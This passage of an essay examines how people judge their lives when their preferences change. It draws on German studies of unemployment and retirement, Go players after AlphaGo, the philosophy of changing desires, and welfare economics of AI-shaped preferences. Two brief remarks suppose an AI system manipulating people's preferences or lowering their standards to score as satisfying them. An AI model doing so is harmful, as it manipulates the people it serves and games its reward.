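Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2014) tested this with the same German panel in *Changing Identity*. A 2011 draft of the paper, which describes the data most fully, covers 696 people who had been unemployed for at least two years before they retired and about 2,100 who retired from a job. All were at least 50 and said they did not intend to work again. Hetschko and colleagues left out people who had become unemployed only in the last year before retirement, since many might already have thought of it as early retirement.

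People who retired from a job reported an average life satisfaction of 7.17 before retirement and 7.16 after. Among people who retired from long-term unemployment, the average rose from 6.12 to 6.47, a gain of about a sixth of a standard deviation. The gap between the two groups therefore shrank by about a third, from 1.05 points to 0.69. Of the unemployed group, 43% became more satisfied, 30% gave the same answer and 27% became less satisfied.

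Retirement is a good test of what happens when people judge their lives by a new standard, because little else changes for these people, who had no job before and have none after. Their household income rose by about 6%, and they became slightly more satisfied with their health, but the gain remained when Hetschko and colleagues allowed for both. In the published analysis, which covered 711 people retiring from unemployment and 1,603 from employment, the estimated extra gain for the unemployed was between 0.18 and 0.35 points, depending on which other factors were included. According to the researchers' summary of *Changing Identity*, the gain was larger among people who had no say in when they retired, which makes it less likely that people simply retired when their lives were already improving.

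Men and women differed in a way that also fits the theory. In the draft, men with no earlier spell of unemployment gained 0.41 points more than similar men retiring from work, and the corresponding figure for women was 0.03. Many women of that generation could regard themselves as homemakers when they lost a job, so they had less to gain from a new role. (Women who had been unemployed before did gain, by about 0.36 points, which the theory doesn't obviously predict.)

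*Pathways to retirement* (Schmälzle, Wetzel and Huxhold, 2019) found the same jump using other methods and a longer period. It modelled life satisfaction from ten years before retirement to ten years after. People who had been unemployed for up to three years gained 0.23 points on retiring, and those unemployed for longer gained 0.49. Both groups' satisfaction then declined, and after ten years it was back at about the level of the year they retired. It had been falling at the same rate before retirement, so without the jump they would probably have ended up lower still.

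Their study also included 674 people who had spent nearly all of the previous ten years neither employed nor looking for work. About 96% of them were women, mostly homemakers in western Germany. In the year they retired, their estimated life satisfaction was 7.35, compared with 7.34 for people retiring from a job. Retirement made no immediate difference to them, presumably because they already had a role that other people accepted. They may have differed from the unemployed in many other ways, including a husband's income and whether they had wanted a job at all, but they had lived for years without a job and were as satisfied as people who had one.

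### What the retirement studies leave open

Some of the gain from retiring may come from security rather than from the new framework. A pension is more certain than unemployment benefit, and a retired person no longer has to worry about finding work or about the state reviewing whether she is trying hard enough. Hetschko and colleagues controlled for how much income people had and whether they had been looking for a job, but it is harder to control for the relief of knowing that the money will keep coming. German law reduces this problem a little, because between 1986 and 2008 many unemployed people over 58 could draw benefits without having to look for work, so the pressure to search had ended before they retired.

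The studies also can't tell whether people changed their own standards or other people stopped judging them. Someone who retires may stop wanting a job, or she may want one as much as ever and be glad that relatives have stopped asking about it. This matters for the idea that people could adapt by revising how they evaluate their lives. If retirees gain because their own aspirations change, the translator might achieve some of that gain alone by deciding to think of herself as retired at 45. If they gain because other people's expectations change, she needs the people around her to change too, which her decision can't bring about.

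The results also don't rule out a change in how people use the answer scale. After retiring, a person may compare herself with other pensioners, many of whom are in poor health, and rate the same life higher. People who retired from jobs did not start giving higher ratings, which counts against the idea that pensioners generally rate their lives more generously. But these people also gave something up when they retired, and more generous ratings could have hidden that loss.

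Researchers also disagree about whether retiring erases the harm of earlier unemployment, though the disagreement is largely between earlier and later work by the same three economists. In their 2011 draft, they looked at 258 people who had still been employed three years before retirement. Average life satisfaction was 6.31 in that last year of work, 6.25 during unemployment and 6.61 after retirement. They concluded that a final spell of unemployment left no lasting harm, and that failing to meet the norm of working was "solely responsible" for the long-lasting loss. In *How retiring makes unemployed happier*, on the economics site VoxEU, they attributed most of the long-term psychological harm to lost identity, because life satisfaction returned to its earlier level. But that earlier level may have been too low. Clark and colleagues had found that satisfaction falls before people lose their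 jobs, so the last year of work is a poor baseline.

They later revised this conclusion in *Looking Back in Anger?* (2014), which used more years of data and found that people who first became unemployed just before retirement were less satisfied once retired than they had been in work. People who had been unemployed earlier in life showed no such effect. In the version published in 2019, whether it was their first spell of unemployment no longer mattered. People who had lost their jobs involuntarily were less satisfied in retirement, by more than their smaller pensions could explain, while those who had helped bring about their own unemployment were not.

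I(retirement age, no job) therefore seems to depend partly on how someone's working life ended. A retired person may be free of the expectation that she should have a job and still mind having been pushed out of her last one. This suggests that a new way of judging her life could help the translator a good deal but leave some of the loss. It might also matter whether she left the trade while she still had clients or waited until she had none.

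### People whom machines already outplay

Unemployed people lose their work as well as their income. Professional players of Go, a board game in which two players compete to surround territory, have kept both and lost only their place as the best players. In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program built by the AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the greatest players of his generation, four games to one. Stronger programs followed, and no human can now compete with them on equal terms.

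The professionals adapted well as players. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin, Jin Kim, Bas van Opheusden and Thomas Griffiths examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used a modern Go program to estimate how each move affected the player's chance of winning, compared with the move the program would have chosen. Human moves improved markedly after superhuman programs appeared. Players also made more moves that nobody had played before in the same position, and these moves were more likely to be good than new moves had been before. Some of this must be imitation of the programs, but Shin and co-authors think the programs also encouraged players to give up traditional strategies and explore.

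Players who made better moves were not necessarily living better. Lee retired in 2019, at 36, and said that even if he became the best player in the world, there was an entity that could not be defeated. In later interviews he described the loss to AlphaGo as the collapse of his world and said he could no longer enjoy the game. He had learned Go as a kind of art that two people make together, and he did not think that art survived once players could look up the right answer. Shin Jin-seo, who is seventeen years younger, became the top-ranked player with a style heavily shaped by studying with AI. The two men may have wanted different things from Go. Stigler and Becker's account of age suggests another explanation, that Lee had more invested in the old way of playing.

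These two men are famous, and their public statements are a poor substitute for a survey of the profession that includes players who left without giving interviews. The institutions of Go also protected them, because tournaments exclude machines, sponsors pay for contests between humans, and audiences want to see a person win. A Go professional can therefore play worse than a machine and still have a career and the respect of others. By contrast, most of the translator's clients did not care who had made the translation.

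For ordinary workers, there is less evidence, and it is out of date. *Artificial intelligence and the wellbeing of workers* (Osea Giuntella, Johannes König and Luca Stella, 2025) used the German panel to compare people in occupations more and less exposed to AI between 2000 and 2020. It found no clear harm to life satisfaction or mental health when exposure was measured by occupation, but small falls in satisfaction with life and work when it was measured by workers' own reports of how much AI affected their jobs. Germany has strong job protection, and the data end before the public release of ChatGPT in 2022, so almost nobody in the study had seen a machine take over the central part of their job. The study is therefore little help in predicting how people in the translator's position will fare.

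### When the change reaches everyone

In nearly all these cases, the people who had to adapt were a minority in a society that still expected adults to work, so the findings could be too pessimistic about a change that affects everyone. If unemployment hurts mainly because it breaks the norm of working, it should hurt less where more people are unemployed. In Britain, the difference in wellbeing between people with and without jobs narrowed when regional unemployment rose, and researchers have found similar patterns in Australia, South Africa and Germany. Alois Stutzer and Rafael Lalive measured the norm more directly, using Swiss regions' votes in a referendum on cutting unemployment benefits. The difference in wellbeing was smaller in regions where fewer people supported the cuts.

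A narrower gap could mean that the unemployed feel less ashamed, but it could also mean that people with jobs have begun to worry about losing them. These studies also compare places where unemployment was somewhat higher or lower, and in all of those places most people who wanted a job had one, so we can't tell from them what happens to a norm when most people can't meet it. The norm might fade, or it might survive for decades among adults who grew up with it, since values that parents pass on to their children can take generations to change.

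Retirement is an encouraging precedent in one respect, because it shows that a society can create a large group of people who don't work and are not ashamed of it. But people generally think retirees have earned their pensions, and the finding that forced unemployment still hurts after retirement suggests that pensioners, too, care whether they left work on acceptable terms. A thirty-year-old who has never had a career could not say she had earned her support through work, and would need some other role that people around her respected, as homemaking once was in western Germany. If she lived on public support, she would also break a second norm that Hetschko and colleagues describe, that people of working age should provide for themselves. Paying her more would not remove that problem unless people stopped seeing the money as a sign that she had failed to earn a living.

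She would need material resources as well as a role. Schmälzle and colleagues found that people who retired from long-term unemployment had the largest jump in satisfaction of any group. Their satisfaction then declined more steeply than that of people who retired from short-term unemployment or from work. The researchers had expected the steeper decline because the long-term unemployed tend to enter old age with less money, less education and worse health.

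## If preferences change, by which preferences is a life judged?

The studies of unemployment and retirement relied on people's own ratings of their lives, and a rating depends on the standard a person applies. Suppose the translator gives each of two possible lives a score out of 10. In one, she keeps working as she used to. In the other, she has an income without working, teaches Portuguese for pleasure and runs her reading group. She scores both lives in her last good year as a translator, and again five years after the commissions stopped.

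| | Working life | Life of leisure |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier self | 10 | 3 |
| Later self | 6 | 8 |

By her earlier ratings, moving from work to leisure was a fall from 10 to 3. By her later ratings, it was a rise from 6 to 8. Each time, she prefers the life she is leading, so her answer to whether the change was good depends on when someone asks. (An "earlier self" is only shorthand for the translator with the preferences she had then. It doesn't imply that she has become someone else.)

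### What makes a life go well

Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and lacks suffering. The table is only indirect evidence for them, because people's ratings of their lives can differ from how they feel day to day, as they did among the long-term unemployed in Germany. If the translator felt about as good from day to day in both lives, a hedonist would call them equally good, whichever self does the rating. This standard stays the same while her preferences change, but it leaves out most of what she cared about. A hedonist would think her life no worse if nobody read her translations, as long as she enjoyed believing that people did.

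Desire theorists hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. They have to decide which of her wants count before they can draw a conclusion from the table, and much of the philosophical work on changing preferences is about how to decide that.

Objective-list theorists hold that some things, such as friendship, knowledge and achievement, are good for people whether or not they want them. They would set the ratings aside and look at what each life contains. As a translator, she did something difficult that other people needed. Now that she has stopped translating, she has more friends and more time to read. An objective-list theorist can conclude that she is wrong to be content, or that she was wrong to dread leisure. A desire theorist would find it hard to conclude either. But people disagree about what belongs on the list and how much each item matters.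 It is also odd to insist that a life is going badly for someone who knows all the facts and finds nothing missing from it.

Some philosophers combine the two approaches and require that a good life be both worthwhile and endorsed by the person living it. Bykvist (2007) points out in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* that this doesn't remove the problem. If work and leisure are equally worthwhile, the person's preference has to break the tie, but her preference has changed, so we still need to know which one counts.

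### Wants she no longer has

One intuitive answer is that only what the translator wants now should count. The philosopher Derek Parfit tested this idea in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) with the case of someone who wanted for years to be a poet and no longer does. Few people think the old ambition gives him a reason to write poems today. Anyone who agrees that it doesn't has accepted that the timing of a desire matters, and so can't argue that his future desires must count as much as his present ones simply because they are all his.

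Another of Parfit's examples supports the opposite conclusion. A young Russian nobleman in the nineteenth century expects to inherit land and wants to give it to the peasants. Fearing he will lose his ideals, he signs a document that gives the land away and that only his wife can revoke, and he makes her promise not to revoke it even if he asks. In middle age, he asks her to revoke it. She may feel that she owes more to the young man than to the man he has become. In *Later selves and moral principles*, Parfit (1973) suggested that different views of personal identity support different moral claims. If being the same person over time is partly a matter of degree, the husband's authority to release her from the promise may weaken as he changes.

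It also matters whether the translator's old wants were conditional on their own persistence, a distinction Bykvist draws. A bachelor may want to marry only if he would still be glad of it once married. But someone who wants to be honest in the future usually wants this even if he stops caring about honesty. The translator may have wanted commissions only for as long as she enjoyed the work, in which case she loses nothing by no longer getting them. She may also have wanted foreign novels to reach English readers in exact translations, whatever she came to feel about it. If machines now translate them well, that wish is satisfied in both of her lives.

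In *Desire, Time, and Ethical Weight*, Bostrom argues against counting only a person's latest desire. He appeals to special relativity, in which observers moving at different speeds can disagree about which of a distant person's desires is the latest. If only the latest desire mattered, someone could escape his obligations by travelling fast enough. This is a problem for a rule about how people should treat others far away, but it does less to support the translator's earlier self, because every observer agrees on the order of the translator's own desires.

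Bostrom also argues that a desire should count in proportion to how long the person holds it. In one example, Alice and Bob each live for two hours, and someone paints a wall after they have died. Alice wanted it yellow throughout her life. Bob wanted it blue for an hour and then green. Bostrom thinks the painter should choose yellow, since this would satisfy Alice completely, while blue or green would only half satisfy Bob.

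If the translator's ratings count in the same way, her twenty years of wanting to translate have a weight of 0.8 and her five later years a weight of 0.2. The working life then scores 9.2 and the life of leisure 4.0. The two would score equally only after she had preferred leisure for seventy years. For someone who left the trade after five years, that would take seventeen and a half years. This could be a reasonable way to judge a whole life after it has ended, but it seems a poor way to judge how the translator is faring this year.

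### Judging each life by how it feels to the person leading it

Bykvist thinks the difficulty goes deeper than a disagreement between two selves, because two principles that sound harmless lead to a contradiction. One is that a life is good for you if you would favour it while leading it. The other is that one life is better for you than another if you would prefer it whichever of the two you led.

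Suppose a different translator is a perfectionist, with these attitudes, in which positive numbers mean that she likes a life and negative ones that she dislikes it:

| | Working life | Life of leisure |
|---|---|---|
| If she works | 0 | −2 |
| If she has leisure | 8 | 6 |

If she works, she is too critical of her own translations to like her life, but she would like a life of leisure even less. If she has leisure, she enjoys her life but imagines that she would enjoy working more. She prefers work in both cases, so the working life should be better for her. But she would like only the life of leisure while leading it, so her preferences rank a life that is not good for her above one that is.

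Bykvist's solution is to give up the principle about preferences and count only how someone feels about a life while leading it. For the original translator, the scores that count are her earlier self's 10 for work and her later self's 8 for leisure. She was therefore better off working, even though she now sincerely believes the opposite.

This conclusion holds only if her two selves use the numbers in the same way. If the later self scores more strictly, so that each of her points is worth one and a half of the earlier self's, then her 8 is worth 12 on the earlier scale and leisure comes out ahead. Unlike Bykvist's contradiction, the verdict on the translator depends on comparing how strongly different possible selves feel, and such comparisons are as hard to check here as they were in the panel surveys.

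Better information might not make the selves agree either. Bykvist points out that what someone would want when fully informed still depends on her character, and these choices change her character. The translator's earlier self could know exactly how contented she would become and still think it a sad way to end up.

Moreno (2025), in *Diachronic or Counterfactual?*, examines a later version of Bykvist's view, which concerns periods within one life. She compares three ways of using a table like the translator's. Applied to the ratings of 10, 3, 6 and 8, they give these results:

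| What counts | Working years | Years of leisure |
|---|---|---|
| Her attitude to each period while she is in it | 10 | 8 |
| All the attitudes she has during the period | 13 | 14 |
| All the attitudes she ever has to the period | 16 | 11 |

The years of leisure come out better only in the middle row. During those years she is fairly satisfied with her present and thinks quite well of her past, whereas during her working years she disliked what lay ahead.

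Bykvist defends the top row with persuasive examples. Suppose someone dislikes both halves of her life when she is young, rating the first −2 and the second −4, but likes both when she is old, rating them 2 and 4. Adding up her ratings gives zero for each half, although her life seems to have improved. Moreno replies that how well off someone is at a time and how good a period is for her are different questions. The first depends on everything she cares about at that time, including her past and future. The second depends on everything she ever feels about that period. Moreno thinks that looking only at someone's present attitude to the present answers neither question.

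The disagreement is about what the earlier self's 3 means, which isn't clear from the rating alone. Moreno gives the example of a young man who loves grapes and knows that he will dislike them when he is old. He would enjoy some grapes now, but he doesn't care whether the old man gets any. If the translator's 3 is like that, it means that leisure would not have suited her then, and it is no reason to judge her present life worse. But if the thought of one day giving up translation distressed her, she had a real wish about her future, and it was not fulfilled.

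For someone who still has a choice, McKerlie (2007) accepts Bykvist's solution in broad terms. Prudence requires her to create whichever future self would have the higher level of wellbeing. That is sensible advice about marriage or a career. It becomes less attractive if she can also choose how easily her future self is pleased, because she could then do best by lowering her standards as far as they will go. (An AI system rewarded for satisfying people would face the same temptation.)

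### Giving every self a vote

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, starts from the same problem. He had spent a long time deciding whether to adopt a child, knowing that becoming a parent might change what he valued. His proposal, as Pettigrew later summarised it, is that someone in this position should think of himself as a collective of selves with different values, and choose on behalf of all of them. The value of each option is a weighted sum:

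V = w(past) × U(past) + w(present) × U(present) + w(future) × U(future)

Each U is the utility that a self assigns to the option, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose the translator is deciding in her last good year whether to leave the trade, and gives no weight to her childhood or student selves. Her present self rates work at 10, and her future self rates it at 6.

| Weights | Working life | Life of leisure |
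|---|---|---|
| Present 0.5, future 0.5 | 8.0 | 5.5 |
| Present 0.2, future 0.8 | 6.8 | 7.0 |

Leisure wins only if the present self's weight is below two ninths, or about 0.22, because she rates work 7 points above leisure, while the later self rates leisure only 2 points above work.

The method makes clear what the two sides disagree about, but the person choosing still has to set the weights. She could give more weight to selves whose values are close to her own, which would fit Parfit's view that the ties between selves vary in strength. She could also give some weight to a past self who made sacrifices for a project she is thinking of abandoning. Either way, her present self decides how much the others matter, and five years later she might decide differently.

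The choice also affects which selves will exist. If the translator keeps her career, she may never become the person who rates work at 6, so it is unclear why that rating should count against the career. Suppose each life is rated only by selves who would exist in it. The working life then scores 10 from both her present self and her unchanged future self. The life of leisure scores between 3 and 8, depending on how her present and future selves are weighted. With the rating of 6 excluded, the working life scores higher whatever the weights.

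All of these calculations assume that the translator knows how she would value leisure. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people can't know how they would value the outcomes of some of their largest choices. Nobody can know what it is like to have a child before having one, she argues, and the experience may also change what the parent values. A prospective parent therefore can't calculate in the usual way which choice has the higher expected value for her. Paul suggests that the prospective parent ask instead whether she wants to discover what that life is like and who she would become.

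The earlier self's 3 may be only a guess, since she had never lived without work. The later self seems the better judge because she has experienced both lives, but she now remembers work with different values and may have forgotten what made it absorbing. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein found a similar difficulty with nudges, which are small changes in how a choice is presented that make people more likely to pick one option. A common test of a nudge is whether people approve of it by their own standards. As Pettigrew explains, if the nudge leads to an experience that changes their values, they may approve afterwards only because their values changed. He proposes applying the weighted sum to such cases. The translator's later approval has the same weakness, but ignoring it would be a mistake, because only she knows what her present life is like.

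### When can economists call a change an improvement?

Economists usually judge a change by whether people prefer its results. This requires that preferences stay the same. In *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences* (2005), the economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker looked for a condition under which economists could still call a change an improvement when preferences do not stay the same.

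He called preferences adaptive if they meet the following condition. Whenever someone living life A prefers life B, she would still prefer B to A after she had moved to B and her preferences had adjusted to it. In symbols, where ≻ with a subscript means "is preferred by someone used to" that life:

if B ≻(A) A, then B ≻(B) A

An improvement sequence is a series of changes in a person's situation, each of which is an improvement by the preferences she has at the time. Von Weizsäcker showed that, given some technical assumptions, these sequences never return to their starting point if preferences are adaptive, but can if they are not. So economists can describe a person with adaptive preferences as making progress even though her standard for it keeps changing.

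Another of Bykvist's examples shows what the condition excludes. An unmarried man would prefer to be married, but he knows that if he married, he would prefer to be single. Each change would look like an improvement, so he could go on marrying and divorcing for ever. The technical assumptions matter because someone could go round in a circle even if every pair of lives met the condition. She could want to move from life A to B, from B to C and from C back to A, and after each move still prefer her new life to the one she had just left.

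Philosophers who follow Jon Elster usually call a preference adaptive when a person has stopped wanting something because she can't have it, and they use the term as a criticism. Von Weizsäcker's condition, by contrast, covers only how someone ranks two lives before and after a move, so it applies equally to a person who moves to Vienna and comes to love opera and to one who has given up hope.

The translator's preferences meet his condition, and her case shows why the result seems to favor the status quo too much. While working she doesn't want leisure, and once used to leisure she doesn't want to go back to work. So no direct move in either direction counts as an improvement, whether it is forcing her out of her career or giving it back five years later. The same holds for people who have adapted to poverty or confinement. If they have come to prefer their situation, no sequence of improvements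 can begin there. If preferences adapted readily enough, this would be true of almost any life.

A gradual change could have a different result. Suppose the translator would have welcomed a four-day week, then, once used to it, a three-day week, and so on until she stopped working. Each step would be an improvement, so leisure would count as progress from her working life, and no sequence of improvements could lead back. But a different series of welcome steps might have led her to another life, and the theory does not rank the two lives. Whoever arranges the steps, such as an employer or a software company, can influence which one she reaches.

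*A Theory of Chosen Preferences* (2021), by Douglas Bernheim and three co-authors, attributes some of the change to people's own choices. In their model, people adopt worldviews that affect how they judge their experiences. Someone considering a new worldview evaluates the future partly by her current outlook and partly by the one she expects to have. The weight she gives to the expected outlook is a trait that Bernheim and his co-authors call mindset flexibility.

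A simplified version, with flexibility written as λ, gives this value for adopting the outlook of the later self and living a life of leisure:

3(1 − λ) + 8λ = 3 + 5λ

As long as the translator can keep a working life worth 10 to her, she has no reason to change her outlook, even if she is completely flexible. If AI takes that life away and leaves only leisure, keeping her old outlook is worth 3, while adopting the new one is worth 4 if λ is 0.2 and 7 if λ is 0.8. If λ is zero, she sees no benefit in changing, even if she knows she would be happier. This plausibly explains why some people reinvent themselves after losing a trade and others refuse to. It is less useful for judging whether they were right, since a very flexible person would have reason to adopt whichever available outlook was easiest to satisfy.

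### Welfare economics when AI can shape preferences

In two 2026 papers, both titled *Post-AGI Economies*, Elija Perrier examines this problem for economies with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can. The papers concern the two main theorems economists use to connect markets with welfare. According to the First Welfare Theorem, competitive markets that meet certain conditions produce an outcome where nobody can do better unless someone else does worse. "Better" here means closer to what a person prefers, and the theorem treats those preferences as coming from outside the market (Perrier 2026).

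An AI system that recommends, persuades and sells at the same time breaks this assumption. Perrier extends the theorem to deal with this. He adds rights that protect autonomy to the list of things people care about, and requires institutions to price, assign or regulate the ways AI could influence choices. The original proof then works again. He also argues that satisfying a preference someone else induced is not equivalent, for a person's welfare, to satisfying one she formed herself. If a leisure company's chatbot had talked the translator into her later preferences, her 8 would overstate her welfare. Perrier gives no rule for how much, and most people's preferences are partly their own and partly shaped by others.

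His other paper deals with the Second Welfare Theorem, under which, in certain conditions, a government can reach any efficient outcome by redistributing resources and leaving the rest to markets. Perrier defines a "manipulation externality". An ordinary externality is a cost that falls on someone outside a transaction, such as smoke from a factory. In a manipulation externality, one party's action changes how another party forms her preferences, so that she wants something else within her budget, and nobody has anticipated, priced, regulated or compensated for the effect. It is worse than smoke in one respect, because it changes the preferences that economists would use to measure the damage.

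Perrier doesn't count every change of preference as manipulation. A change is "benign for the support", meaning that the prices and transfers still work, if it comes from the person's own legitimate learning or from public information. It is also benign if the person still doesn't prefer anything else she can afford to what she already has. This last condition makes sense in a proof about prices, because a contented person won't disturb the market. But it would be a bad test of whether the change was good for her, because the change would pass even if a system had persuaded the translator to be satisfied with whatever she was given.

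In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Keyun Ruan (2026), of Harvard's Human Flourishing Program, proposes that we stop measuring value by satisfied preferences. She warns that a system can become very good at satisfying wants it helped to create. She would instead judge an institution or technology by how much it adds to people's lasting ability to flourish, compared with what would have happened without it. Health, relationships, meaning and control over one's own life would all count, and a large gain in one could not make up for a serious enough loss in another.

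This is close to an objective-list theory, and by its standards a life of leisure could be lacking even if the translator rated it at 10. But it can't yet be used to evaluate her table, because Ruan sets out the theory without equations or measurements and leaves users to specify the thresholds and a legitimate procedure for making decisions. If that procedure includes asking people what matters to them, their answers will depend partly on the lives they have got used to.

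### Redesigned desires

All these difficulties are harder to resolve if people can choose their desires directly. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) imagines a world where everything has gone well with advanced AI, people no longer need to do anything for practical reasons, and human nature is "fully malleable". Hammerton (2024) explains in a review that Bostrom distinguishes two kinds of redundancy. In shallow redundancy, machines do all the paid work, but people can still occupy themselves with learning, exercise and hobbies. In deep redundancy, even those activities become pointless, because a machine can condition someone's muscles while she sleeps or put a language into her brain without any study. The translator's life of leisure is an example of shallow redundancy. In deep redundancy, nobody would need her evening class to learn Portuguese.

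People who could edit their own minds need never feel bored. Bostrom replies that by changing their brains they could remove boredom, which is a feeling, but not boringness, which is a feature of the activity itself. An activity could still be boring however fascinated the person doing it felt.

He illustrates the point with Peer, a character in Greg Egan's 1994 novel *Permutation City*. Peer lives as software and has carved 162,329 table legs so far. He can think of nothing more satisfying than reaching 200,000. Before this he wrote more than 300 comic operas and spent 67 years studying the brain. Another part of his software assigns him new passions at random intervals, and he finds each one completely absorbing while it lasts.

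If Peer filled in a table like the translator's, he would give his present life a 10. By Bykvist's rule, it would be an excellent life, and a hedonist would have little to object to. In *Complex Novelty* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, calls the passage horrifying. He objects that carving table legs is an unworthy use of a human mind, and that Peer learned nothing new from the latest leg. He thinks someone who changes so little is scarcely experiencing time.

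Many people share this reaction, but it is hard to say how much it proves. One reader replied to Yudkowsky that people also enjoy doing things for their own sake, without learning anything. Bostrom himself suggests that some pleasures are renewable, and that someone's 162,330th cup of tea (one more than Peer's tally) might be worth as much as one she drank a century earlier. If that is true of tea, a critic of Peer has to explain why it isn't true of table legs. Part of the answer may be that drinking tea takes a few minutes of a life that contains other things. It may also matter that Peer's interests arrive at random, so nothing he has learned or cared about leads to the next one.

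Scott Alexander, in his *Book Review* of *Deep Utopia*, describes people who live so long that they may run out of new art to appreciate. Bostrom suggests that they could then adjust what they count as interesting and learn to enjoy finer differences. A wine taster does something similar, and few people would call it cheating. But if people may adjust the standard whenever they run out of things that meet it, boringness is no longer a check on their feelings, and the original problem returns. Peer could claim that he too has learned to appreciate finer differences between table legs.

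Bostrom is fairly optimistic that great pleasure and beauty could make up for some loss of meaning. Hammerton objects that Bostrom doesn't explain how to weigh these gains against the loss, which anyone would need to know to decide whether such a life was worth choosing. The same problem arises on a much smaller scale for the translator, if leisure has given her more pleasure and less achievement.

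In *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel doubts that the world Bostrom describes would last. Some goods are positional, such as coming first in a contest, and no technology can give them to everyone. People also can't have complete control over one another. Once any AI system or altered human line can copy itself and pass on its traits, the lines that reproduce fastest will spread until they compete for energy and space, even with those who have no interest in reproducing. Peer, for example, would have to defend his warehouse from neighbours who wanted the space. Schwitzgebel concludes that people in such a world would have plenty of difficult and important things to do.

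He presents this partly as a guess, since a government or a dominant AI system might be able to limit copying for a very long time. If he is right, people who redesign themselves to be content with very little may also struggle to keep even that. But having to compete doesn't make a life good. The translator was still competing for commissions in her first bad year, when she was worse off than at any time since.

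## When is adapting to circumstances a loss of autonomy?

The translator in the original example lost her commissions, and over five years her desires changed in response. She did not deliberately change them, and nobody persuaded her to. Influence by another agent, including an AI system, raises the separate question of manipulation. Even if her life is now going well, she may have lost some autonomy, which roughly means running her own life by her own judgment.

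### The fox and the grapes

Elster (1983), in *Sour Grapes*, took the problem from a fable in which a fox can't reach some grapes, decides that they are sour, and stops wanting them. His target was utilitarianism, the view that policy should satisfy people's wants as far as possible. A utilitarian would see no loss in keeping the fox away from the grapes, since he thinks they are sour anyway. But he thinks so only because he expects to go without them. Elster called preferences that arise this way adaptive. (Von Weizsäcker's condition is a different use of the word.)

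LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* describes adaptation, in Elster's sense, as an unconscious reaction to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort that psychologists used to explain the free-choice experiments. Elster contrasted it with character planning, in which someone recognizes that her options are limited and deliberately shapes her wants to fit them. Both end with a person who wants what she can get, so they can look alike from outside. Elster thought that people who adapt tend to give up more than they need to, as Colburn (2011) recounts in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*. They also usually come to think less of what is out of reach, whereas a planner learns to think better of what she has.

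Elster regarded character planning as compatible with autonomy and sour grapes as a threat to it, so he needed a test for autonomous wants. He rejected several positive definitions and settled for a negative one, under which a want is autonomous if none of the irrational mechanisms on his list produced it. Colburn objects that this definition is circular, because we need to know what autonomy is before we can say why a mechanism belongs on the list.

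If sour grapes are on the list because the process is unconscious, the test also gives the wrong answer in ordinary cases. Hardly anyone decides to become hungry or sleepy, but it would be strange to conclude that people lose some of their autonomy whenever this happens.

### People who have learned to want little

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum worried about a more serious kind of adaptation, in which people learn to expect little because they have long been poor or oppressed. Since such people may say they are satisfied, Sen and Nussbaum proposed judging people's circumstances by their capabilities, meaning what they are able to do and be.

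Nussbaum describes women in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh who had no electricity, teachers or bus service and saw nothing wrong with this, since they had never known anything else. She accepts some adaptation, such as when a child gives up wanting to fly like a bird and so avoids a lifetime of frustration. Nussbaum thinks we need an account of what people have a right to expect to tell the two cases apart. She uses her list of central capabilities, which implies that the women had a right to teachers but that nobody has a right to fly.

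The translator's case falls somewhere between these. Unlike flying, her old career was possible for twenty years, but people aren't obviously entitled to a career in literary translation the way they are to schooling. Whether she adapted to an injustice or to a fact of life depends on whether society owed her that work or a fair substitute, which can't be determined from her psychology.

The philosopher Serene Khader thinks that outsiders often misread people in bad conditions. *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, summarizes her 2011 book on the subject. One of her examples is a woman who risks HIV infection because refusing unprotected sex would anger her husband. The woman needs his income and fears for her physical safety, so she has made a reasonable bargain among bad options, but an observer might conclude that she places little value on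 her health. Khader warns observers against treating a choice as proof of what someone would want with better options, and against mistaking an unfamiliar way of life for a deprived one.

Khader applies the criticism only to preferences that are inconsistent with basic flourishing, that arose in conditions that do not support flourishing, and that the person might be persuaded to change if she examined them and experienced something better. Even then, Khader denies that the person lacks autonomy. People with such preferences usually fail to want their own good only in some parts of life, and they often resist in others. Khader wants development workers to discuss with them what a good life would be and how to reach it.

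A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews finds a gap in this argument. Khader argues partly from the harm done when outsiders treat poor women as lacking autonomy, for instance by encouraging them to abandon their whole system of values. That harm is a good reason not to treat them that way, but it doesn't show that they have autonomy. The reviewer also asks why anyone should call the reasonable bargains adaptive preferences, since the problem lies only in the women's options.

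That second objection applies to many people who lose work to machines. If the translator spends her first bad year correcting machine drafts at a third of her old rate, an economist might record that she prefers this to her alternatives. She does, but her wants have not adapted, since she would return to her old commissions at once if she could. *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2018) goes further, arguing that if such preferences are a problem, it is for some reason other than being adaptive.

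### Approving of a desire, and of how it arose

In 1971, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished between what a person wants and what she wants to want. Others, notably Gerald Dworkin, developed this into an account of autonomy, on which a person is autonomous if she can step back from her desires and either accept them or try to change them in light of her higher-order preferences. An addict who hates his craving fails this test, but the translator passes if she is glad to have become someone who cares about teaching. Only what she approves of now counts on this account, so it doesn't matter that her desires followed her options or that she dreaded this very change in her first bad year.

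Marilyn Friedman challenges the hierarchical account of autonomy with the example of a woman brought up to obey her husband. The woman doesn't want to wash the dishes, but wishes she had no such disobedient desires. On that account, she would become more autonomous by suppressing her reluctance. Friedman thinks the opposite may well be true, and that the woman's reluctance deserves more weight than her wish to be obedient. Colburn adds that this wish might itself be a case of sour grapes, if her society has little to offer an independent woman. Appealing to what people want to want therefore doesn't avoid the problem of adaptation, because people can adapt those desires too.

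John Christman looked at how the desire arose. On his account, roughly, a desire is autonomous if the person would not have resisted its development had she been paying attention to it. She must also be able to think about it clearly and without deceiving herself. The desires of Friedman's obedient wife are not autonomous if she would have objected to her training had she understood it. Giving up an ambition because it has become hopeless can be autonomous, since many people would look back on that process and consider it sensible.

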